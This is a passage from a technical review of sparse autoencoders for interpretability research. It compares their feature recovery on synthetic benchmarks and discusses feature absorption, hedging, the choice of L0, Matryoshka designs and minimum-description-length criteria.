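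The repetition matters when directions overlap. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and direction 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with direction 1. A single pass gives feature 2 a reading of 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, FISTA converges to a coefficient of 0.9 for feature 1. The remaining error has a dot product of 0.06 with direction 2, which is less than the penalty, so feature 2 gets a coefficient of zero.

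Barin-Pacela and colleagues planted between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 present at a time, and trained on 5,000 activations. To test combinations absent from training, they had feature 1 occur only with features from the first half of the list during training and only with features from the second half in the harder test. They scored codes by the correlation between each feature's true strength and the coefficient of its matched latent, averaged over features.

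The trained SAEs mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4. Replacing their encoders with FISTA while keeping their dictionaries made little difference. A method that learns its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates scored between 0.75 and 0.95 at the smaller sizes. FISTA with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor, since no encoder can find the right features if the dictionary's directions are wrong.

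Some of the paper's other results complicate this. A TopK SAE trained on 100 features learned a good dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions, and its own codes scored about 0.87. The appendix also reports that switching to FISTA consistently improved on the original SAEs, especially on combinations held out of training, and in one place it calls the encoder the bottleneck. The main text, however, describes the same switch as having no meaningful effect.

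The alternating method also failed at 5,000 features, where its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see learning large dictionaries as the main open problem. But this test used only 5,000 training activations with 10 features present in each, so each feature appeared only about 10 times. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the method scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared about 10 times and 0.98 when it appeared about 100 times. A shortage of data could explain much of the failure at 5,000 features. It does not explain the SAEs' poor results in the 100-feature experiment, where their scores stayed at or below about 0.45 even with 100,000 activations.

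*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with a million generated activations. It planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 present at a time. It too kept each trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. When all features were equally frequent, the results were as follows.

| SAE | Planted features | Average cosine of directions | Code score, SAE encoder | Code score, FISTA |
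|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

According to both papers, a better encoder cannot make up for a bad dictionary. The papers differ on whether the encoder matters otherwise, and Choi and colleagues have the clearer evidence that it does. When the dictionary is nearly right, the encoder causes most of the remaining error. Most of the SAE dictionaries in the other study were too poor to reveal this effect.

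Choi and colleagues also tested whether a better encoder *during training* leads to a better dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, computes every code with FISTA before each dictionary update. It then refits the active coefficients without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and discourages similar directions among latents that are active together. It recovered both the directions and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings (four dictionary sizes by four frequency distributions). This suggests that learning the dictionary and computing the codes are not really separate problems, because when the encoder activates the wrong latents, training updates the wrong directions. ConSDL changes three things at once, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain comes from FISTA. The success of the simpler alternating method on small problems suggests that FISTA contributes a good deal.

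The table also rules out a simple ranking of SAE types. TopK was the only type that worked in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test, but with 12,288 features it did worse than the ordinary ReLU SAE. Its average cosine there was 0.181, little better than chance.

In these tests, dictionaries that agreed more closely between random starts were also closer to the truth. Across methods and settings, the correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Agreement was therefore a good guide to correctness here, but the planted features were sampled independently, so little in the data would lead separate runs to merge the same features and reach the same wrong answer.

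### An encoder that exploits interference

More powerful encoders do not always help. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are present at a time. Some occur together more often than chance, and many are nested, so that a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is. The standard SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs for language models to have too few latents as well. It therefore cannot recover every feature, but each latent could still represent one feature cleanly.

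Each latent is treated as a detector for the feature it matches best and given an F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, averaged about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations given to the SAEs.

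Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance despite having the best latents. SAEs that use *matching pursuit* had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on both F1 and the match between directions. Matching pursuit picks the latent with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between the features' directions. More overlap lowered explained variance for the other SAEs but raised it for matching pursuit, even as matching pursuit's F1 score and match with the true directions both fell.

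By a rough calculation, among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it and can remove less than 2 per cent of its squared length. In 256 dimensions, the figures are about 0.22 and 5 per cent. A search that picks the best remaining direction at each step therefore reduces the error faster when the same number of directions share fewer dimensions, whether or not the directions it picks correspond to features that are present.

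Matching pursuit also misestimates the strengths of overlapping features. Suppose two features have strengths 1 and 0.8, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The first step gives feature 1 a coefficient of $1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.4$, because part of feature 2 lies along its direction. The second step gives feature 2 a coefficient of only 0.6. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that FISTA avoids this error because it adjusts all the coefficients together and can drop a latent that it activated earlier.

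Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit, and that this may be why the simple encoder of an ordinary SAE is hard to beat. But this may not apply to every expressive encoder. ConSDL's encoder is also more expressive, but it penalizes large codes and can correct its earlier choices, and ConSDL recovered its planted features almost perfectly. Those features were independent and the dictionary was the right size, so the result doesn't show how ConSDL would do with nested features and too few latents.

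Training details also affect the results of this benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE types on it with 20 active latents, Matryoshka had the *lowest* average similarity to the true directions, at 0.31, and TopK the highest, at 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used somewhat different metrics and training settings. They found that Matryoshka SAEs can end up with many dead latents, and they changed the training loss to reduce the number.

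### Matched latents that do nothing

A latent's direction can match a feature's almost perfectly without the latent activating when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests this in a small network where the experimenter plants the features but training determines their directions. The network compresses 32 features of unequal importance, each absent 95 per cent of the time, into 8 dimensions. After training, it represents only 22 of them.

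The audit trains SAEs with 128 latents on this network's activations and counts a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a latent's direction is at least 0.9, ignoring sign. Again, the SAE that reconstructs the activations best recovers the fewest features. A TopK SAE with 13 active latents has a reconstruction loss of 0.0003 and recovers 11 per cent of the 22 features. With 4 active latents, the loss is about 34 times higher, but the SAE recovers all 22 features.

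For every recovered feature, the audit then removes the matched latent's contribution and checks whether the network's output changes. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents had no effect, because they were never active when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 had no effect, and some of these had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

The first cause was that, in the degraded SAE, other latents often had larger values than the matched one and kept it out of the $k$ largest. The second cause is the geometry of superposition, which affects good SAEs too. As in the two-feature example $h = f_1 - f_2$, the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. A latent that points along the first feature's direction has a cosine similarity of −1 with the second, so it matches both if the sign is ignored. But its coefficient can only be positive, so it activates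 only for the first feature. Removing it does nothing when the second feature is present, although moving the activation in the opposite direction strengthens the second feature. Someone could therefore use this latent to steer the network, but would never detect the second feature by monitoring it.

A signed score, such as the one Korznikov and colleagues use, rejects these opposite matches, but it does not catch latents that TopK sets to zero because other latents have larger activations. The audit also covered a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a closely matching latent, and one of those seven latents was inert. Seven latents are far too few to estimate a rate.

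### From planted features to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty. Its features are fixed directions, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model, whose features may not be. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that their planted features are independent and that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. Both arguments assume that the planted problem is no harder than the real one in other ways.

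That assumption is doubtful for the 3,200 planted directions. Under the compressed-sensing bound given earlier, a method such as FISTA needs about $C k \log(n/k)$ dimensions to recover codes from a known dictionary. In experiments with up to 200 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery becomes reliable at about $C = 2$. If the same constant holds for larger problems, the tests compare as follows.

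| Test | Features | Present at a time | Dimensions | Dimensions needed if $C = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 |
| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 | 60 | 768 | 472 |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 | 60 | 768 | 639 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 420 |

Korznikov and colleagues' test has about half the dimensions that FISTA would need, even if it were given the true dictionary. TopK succeeded when the features were equally frequent, which shows that the directions can still be learned and that the other three SAEs failed at something possible. But the test's space may be much more crowded than a language model's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with 2,304 dimensions per layer, would overlap about as much as the features in their benchmark. The average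 cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15 in that benchmark, compared with about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

The recovery rates depend heavily on the number of features, how often each occurs and how much they overlap. Nobody knows these values for a real network, so the rates cannot serve as estimates for language models. Choi and colleagues found that several SAE types do well when the dictionary is small and features occur with fairly even frequency, but badly when the dictionary is large and many features are rare. They suggest these differences explain why earlier planted tests reached opposite conclusions about SAEs.

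The evidence about scores carries over better. Inferring from high explained variance that an SAE has found the true features relies on a general rule, which one clear counterexample can refute. These tests supply several, including cases where the SAE with the best reconstruction had the worst directions. Similarly, the causal audit shows that high cosine similarity does not establish that a latent detects its feature.

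Most planted tests define the true features as the factors that generated the data, and no network computes anything with them. The causal audit uses a network, but one trained only to reproduce its input. These tests therefore cannot show whether an SAE finds the directions that a language model computes with, which may differ from the generating factors, as in the bracket example.

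## Features that occur together

Most of the planted tests draw each feature independently of the others, but in language one property often implies another. Every dog is an animal, and every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S. When features are linked this way, an SAE's training objective can favor a wrong dictionary even if the layer has enough dimensions for all its features to be at right angles, so the failure does not depend on superposition.

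### A parent and a child at right angles

Suppose a *child* feature occurs only together with its *parent*, in a fraction $q$ of the parent's occurrences. The parent's direction $w_1$ and the child's direction $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The layer then produces only two nonzero activations, $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$. Two dictionaries reproduce both perfectly.

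| Dictionary | Code for parent alone | Code for parent and child | Average L1 | At $q = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair: $w_1$ and $w_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | $1 + q$ | 1.25 |
| Merged pair: $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | about $1 + 0.41q$ | 1.10 |

The averages are per occurrence of the parent. The merged pair also has the lower L0, 1 against 1.25.

No dictionary with directions of length 1 can reproduce the two activations with a lower L1 norm than the merged pair. The L1 norm of a code is at least the length of the activation it reproduces, and the merged pair reaches this minimum on both activations because each has a latent pointing in its direction. With enough latents, the L1 penalty would similarly favour a separate latent for every distinct activation, so the dictionary would list inputs rather than features.

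An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the merged code by giving the parent's latent the encoder weights $w_1 - w_2$, which produce 1 for the parent alone and 0 when the child is also present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Cosine matching would miss it because the parent's latent still has exactly the right decoder direction.

They also show that training can slide into absorption gradually. Let the child's latent take in an amount $\delta$ of the parent, so that it points along $w_2 + \delta w_1$. Reconstruction remains perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. With directions scaled to length 1, the L1 norm for parent and child together is

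$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at the true pair to 1.41 at the merged pair. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The experiment used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the merged pair for those two and recovered the other two correctly.

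If the parent's strength varies, absorption is only partial. In one run, an activation with both features at strength 1 gave coefficients of 1.27 for the child's latent and 0.22 for the parent's. The coefficient of the parent's latent fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. These numbers fit $\delta = 0.78$, meaning that the child's latent always supplies 0.78 of the parent and the parent's latent adds whatever is missing.

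Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The test had 12 features and allowed an average of two active latents per activation. Representing the true features would take an average of 2.14, slightly over the limit, but absorption reduces this to 1.9. With a looser limit, a dictionary of the true features and one with absorption would both reconstruct perfectly, so their losses would be equal.

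A general direction can also replace several specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) considers children with directions $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the part they share and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to one another. If $k$ children are present and each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, coding them separately gives a total penalty of $\lambda k$. A single latent along $v$ reduces the penalty to $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it has the lower total loss when $\alpha^2 < \lambda(1 - 1/k)$. With three children and $\lambda = 0.3$, the dictionary loses the distinctions between them if $\alpha$ is below 0.45.

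Correlation alone need not prevent a dictionary from separating features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that features must meet for an optimal dictionary to keep them separate. Dictionary learning tends to preserve features when switching one off leaves the others free to take their full range of values. Highly correlated features can meet this condition, but a parent and child feature do not, because switching off the parent forces the child off as well.

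By this criterion, a child that sometimes occurs alone should be safe. Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5 per cent of the time, but the parent's latent still dropped from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present. However, the criterion describes optimal dictionaries, and a trained SAE may not be optimal.

### Words that seem to lose their first letter

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature with known labels, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations at the new word. They then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection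 from Google DeepMind.

No SAE latent was as good a classifier as the probes. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

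Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other latent. When they first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. This is good evidence that absorption hides a feature the network uses, not just a property that a human labeller cares about.

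Their measure of absorption automates this test:

- For each letter, find the latent or small group of latents that detects it. A group is acceptable because an SAE may, for example, have separate latents for capital and lowercase L.
- Collect the words on which all these latents are silent but the probe is right.
- On each such word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter depends on each active latent.
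- Count the word as a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The effect is measured in logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. SAEs they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, also showed absorption. They plot the rates but give no overall figure. The rates rise as SAEs become wider or sparser, and they vary greatly between letters.

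The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is merely weak. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, because a given word always starts with the same letter. The rates for spelling are therefore weak evidence of how often SAEs would miss a looser concept, such as deception.

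### Too few latents

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes latents to mix correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with fewer latents than there were features. The latents included parts of correlated features that had no latent of their own, when ideally each would represent only one feature.

In the parent and child example, with only one latent and no penalty, the direction that minimizes squared error is the main axis of the activations. For $q = 0.25$, that axis is $w_1 + 0.30\,w_2$. Using it instead of $w_1$ lowers the average error per occurrence of the parent from 0.25 to 0.17, so minimizing the loss gives a direction that matches neither feature. For $q = 0.2$, the child component is 0.24 times the parent component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on that case and found a component of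 about a quarter.

A stronger L1 penalty did not help here, because the child never occurs alone, so mixing it into the latent does not make the latent active more often. A stronger penalty did help when the two features were only positively correlated. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. When the SAE had one latent for each feature, it learned both correlated features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

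Nobody knows which features an SAE trained on a language model is missing, so the team measured hedging indirectly. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should move as that feature is removed from it. To measure this, the team compared each old latent's direction with its direction in a copy trained for equally long without the extra latents. They took the part of the difference that lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement made with 64 random directions.

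SAEs for Gemma-2-2B showed much more hedging at widths of 4,096 and below, and some remained even at 65,536. This dependence on width supports the explanation. The amount that remains in wide SAEs is harder to interpret. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so ordinary training noise may move old latents along the same directions that new latents tend to learn. The comparison with random directions would not remove that overlap.

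### Too few active latents

An SAE can have the right number of latents and still mix features if too few may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from five perpendicular features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative.

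When the limit is too low, the SAE has to leave out some features that are present. It can reduce its average error by mixing features that often occur together into the same latents. In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore lead someone to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is too low, so better initialization would not fix the problem.

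Setting L0 too high also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low damaged every latent. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the dictionary.

| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| What favours the wrong dictionary | Sparsity | Reconstruction | Reconstruction under a tight limit |
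| Do the features have latents? | Yes, parent and child | Some do not | Yes |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy, or close to it | Any correlation | Any correlation |
| What reduces it | Fewer latents, higher L0 | More latents | Higher L0 |

Reducing hedging and reducing absorption therefore require opposite changes in width. L0 looks easier to choose, if the right value can be found without knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. Mixing makes latents share components, which raises this average, and in the planted test the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 they chose this way coincided with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is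 too low.

The first-letter results suggest that one L0 value may not suit every feature. F1 scores were best at the lowest L0 for rare letters such as Z, and at an L0 of around 30 to 50 for other letters. Absorption can still occur at the correct L0, because the merged pair still has a smaller L1 norm than the true pair.

### A test of the merging prediction

The parent-child example has only two features and no overlap. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the general question as an open problem: when does the best sparse dictionary recover the true directions, and when does it merge those that occur together? *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that Levine's research agenda proves the answer for two nested features. The best dictionary has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum of parent and child, as in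 the merged pair above. The theorem assumes *exact coding*, meaning that every activation gets the best possible code for the dictionary.

Plascencia tested whether trained SAEs merge features in this way, using an experiment specified in the same agenda. He planted 256 features along random directions in 64 dimensions and arranged them in 128 pairs. In some runs all the features were independent. In others, some or all of the pairs were nested, so that one feature in the pair (the child) could occur only with the other (the parent). Feature strengths ranged from 1 to 2. He used plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

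Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, with 20 random starts for each of ten settings. None fully recovered the features, which would have required each of the 256 features to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Only 0.42 per cent of the features had such a latent. None of the SAEs contained a merge either, meaning a latent close to a positive combination of two features but not close to either one. The table shows six of the ten settings, with the numbers of active latents calculated from his reported densities.

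| Latents | Penalty $\lambda$ | Nested pairs | Median best cosine | Active latents | Features truly present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | half | 0.47 | 80 | 6 |
| 256 | 0.003 | half | 0.73 | 115 | 6 |
| 256 | 0.01 | half | 0.58 | 122 | 6 |
| 256 | 0.01 | none | 0.58 | 123 | 8 |
| 256 | 0.01 | all | 0.47 | 115 | 4 |
| 512 | 0.001 | half | 0.71 | 120 | 6 |

Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an explained variance above 0.998 in every setting. But the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, counting even very small coefficients. The average number of active latents exceeded the 64 dimensions of the space in every setting. Since 64 independent directions can reproduce any activation in that space, accurate reconstruction with such codes is almost no evidence about the features. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

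In the setting with the best median for 256 latents, doubling the number of training updates raised that median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Replacing the specified optimizer, which computes each update from the full dataset, with the usual small-batch one gave the same plateau about 64 times faster. Plascencia used the faster version to cover all 165 settings in the specification, with 3,300 further fits, and again found no recovery and no merge. A third of those SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. Among the rest, no setting matched more than 4.6 per cent of the features on average.

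This is a single-author preprint on one type of SAE, and every run used the same random draw of feature directions. The result was stable across thousands of fits under these conditions, but those fits do not establish how far it extends. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in a much more crowded space, and Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE learned nearly correct directions with four features per dimension, as here. So neither a ReLU encoder nor this much crowding always produces the diffuse phase.

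### Why trained SAEs may miss the predicted optimum

The theorem and the experiment involve different minimization problems, because an SAE has to compute its codes in one pass. One pass is enough to produce either the true code or the merged one when features are perpendicular, as in the absorption experiments. But when eight features are present among 256 overlapping directions in 64 dimensions, interference shifts a typical reading by about 0.5, compared with feature strengths between 1 and 2.

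A dense code whose dictionary is the 64 axes of the space and their 64 opposites avoids this difficulty. A single pass through a ReLU encoder reproduces every activation exactly, whatever the features are, with at most one latent active from each opposite pair. In the experiment without nesting, this code has an average L1 norm of about 28, compared with 12 for the true code. Plascencia's loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 norm. At his strongest penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$, the dense code has a loss of 0.28 and the true code would have a loss of 0.12.

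An SAE with the true dictionary therefore has a lower loss than one with a dense, wrong dictionary only if encoding errors add less than 0.16, which requires an explained variance above about 0.98. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the explained variance must exceed about 0.998. An encoder that handles interference poorly may well fall short, and the dense dictionary is then better by the SAE's own objective. This rough calculation does not prove that the diffuse solutions are optimal. Plascencia leaves open whether they come from the encoder, the number of features, the finite data or the path of training.

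Merging features also offered little advantage in this experiment. A nested child appeared in only one in 32 of its parent's occurrences. At that rate ($q = 1/32$) and with equal strengths, the true pair has an L1 norm of 1.031 and the merged pair 1.013, a reduction of less than 2 per cent. The strengths of parent and child also varied independently, so no single merged direction could fit every joint occurrence. Nesting more pairs made children both rarer and more dependent on their parents, and Plascencia notes that the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

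Finding no merges in these runs is therefore weak evidence that absorption does not occur elsewhere. The experiment is better evidence that a theorem about optimal dictionaries may not describe what a trained SAE has learned.

### SAEs that build in a hierarchy

Absorption works because the parent's latent can rely on the child's latent to cover for it. A Matryoshka SAE, introduced earlier, takes that help away during part of the training. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for female words that stops responding to "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name. To prevent this, each nested group of latents has its own loss, and training minimizes the sum:

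$$\sum_{m} \Big( \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c_m \rVert_1 \Big),$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $c_m$ is their part of the code.

In the earlier parent and child example, suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent and the second adds the child's. If the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present, the first reconstruction omits both features, giving an error of 2. If it is active, the reconstruction omits only the child, giving an error of 1. Absorption therefore adds $q$ to the average reconstruction error per occurrence of the parent, but saves only about $1.59\lambda q$ in penalties across both groups. The true pair has a lower total loss than the merged pair whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.63.

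*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption on Gemma-2-2B and on a model trained on simple stories. It also reports better results on sparse probing and on erasing chosen concepts from the model's activations, but slightly worse reconstruction. These results are consistent with those on *SynthSAEBench*, where many features are nested and Matryoshka SAEs have the highest F1 scores.

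The method also reintroduces hedging, because the first group of latents acts as a very narrow SAE. For $q = 0.25$, the best single latent is still $w_1 + 0.30\,w_2$, not the parent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging. They found that adjusting the weight of each group's loss could improve the balance, but both problems remained.

Other designs represent the hierarchy more directly. Plascencia's survey of this work describes SAEs that add an explicit hierarchy of meanings, arrange latents in a tree, or learn parent-child links along with the features. Another design uses matching pursuit. Its developers report that the design captures hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs miss, but it matched the true features poorly on *SynthSAEBench*.

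A tree also needs a rule for deciding which latents are related. If the rule required only that the parent be active whenever the child is, a latent that is active on nearly every input would count as the parent of almost everything. Tree SAE, one of the designs in Plascencia's survey, therefore adds a condition on reconstruction. All these designs assume that the latents already correspond roughly to features, which was not the case in Plascencia's experiment. It is an open question whether they would recover more of his planted features, but testing this would take only about ten minutes of computing for 20 SAEs.

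## Choosing the shortest description instead of the sparsest

The parent and child example showed that the sparsest dictionary can be the wrong one. Sparsity is also a crude measure of simplicity, because it counts the active latents but leaves out how many latents there are to choose from and how precisely their strengths must be stated. *Minimum description length* (MDL) converts all three into bits and selects the explanation with the lowest total.

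### Counting the bits

An efficient code gives common events short labels and rare events long ones. An event with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a one-in-eight event takes 3 bits. For a latent that is on with probability $p$ and otherwise off, the average cost is its *entropy*:

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac1p + (1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

A complete description has two parts, the model and the data encoded using the model. A more detailed model takes more bits to write down but reduces the bits needed to describe each data point.

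Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a code for each activation. Among SAEs whose reconstruction error stays below a chosen tolerance, the best one needs the fewest bits. As a quick upper estimate for one activation, they use

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

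where $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ the number of bits for each strength. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of saying which latent is active. Their example is a layer of GPT-2 with 768 dimensions and 7 bits per number.

| Description of one activation | Active units | Units to choose from | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 |
| The raw activation | 768 | no choice needed | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
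| One unit for every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, which is the product of 7 and 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers. The SAE still has the shortest description after this correction.

They call the comparison slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact. This difference matters more than they suggest. If the raw activation may also lose 7 per cent of its variance, it can in theory be coded in about 1.9 bits per number, or 1,470 bits in total, even in the least compressible case (independent Gaussian numbers with equal spread). That removes most of the SAE's advantage over the raw activation, although the SAE's 1,405 bits is itself only an upper estimate.

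### Why sparsity alone leads to wider dictionaries

Minimizing L0 with no other penalty produces the dictionary in the last row of the table, which is a lookup table with one latent for every activation.

Under MDL, widening the dictionary lengthens the description only slightly, because the number of bits needed to identify a latent grows with the logarithm of the number of latents. In the GPT-2 example, reducing L0 from 65 to 60 would offset widening the dictionary from 25,000 latents to about 87,000.

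Storing the dictionary takes bits too. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes 134 million bits, as much as the codes for about 96,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because they become negligible over a large dataset. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but a lookup table grows with the data. Naming an entry in a table of 8 billion activations takes only 33 bits, compared with 1,405 for the SAE's code, but storing each entry takes another 5,376. Without counting the bits needed to store the entries, the lookup table would look like the best explanation, even though it only memorizes the data.

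A milder form of the same problem is *feature splitting*, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose features A and B are each present 10 per cent of the time, with fixed strengths. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. A second has three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together, so only one is ever active at a time. The second dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present. Its description length, however, depends on how often the features occur together.

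| A and B both present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The three-latent dictionary becomes the shorter description once A and B occur together on about 2.5 per cent of inputs. Choosing the minimum description length (MDL) therefore limits splitting, but it still gives a common combination its own latent, even if A and B are separate factors in the data.

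### Features that can be read separately

A short description can be impossible to understand. A powerful non-linear decoder might allow a shorter description of activations than an SAE does, but the meaning of each number in that description could depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". A person can then study one latent without checking thousands of others.

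Ordinary SAEs meet the requirement because their decoders add up directions. Decoders that arrange latents in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, also meet it. But the requirement comes from the needs of human readers, and there is no obvious reason why a network would satisfy it.

MDL can also settle some ties that the standard SAE criteria leave open. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, along with $w_3 = (w_2 - w_1)/\sqrt2$. Then

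$$w_1 + w_2 = 2w_1 + \sqrt2\,w_3 ,$$

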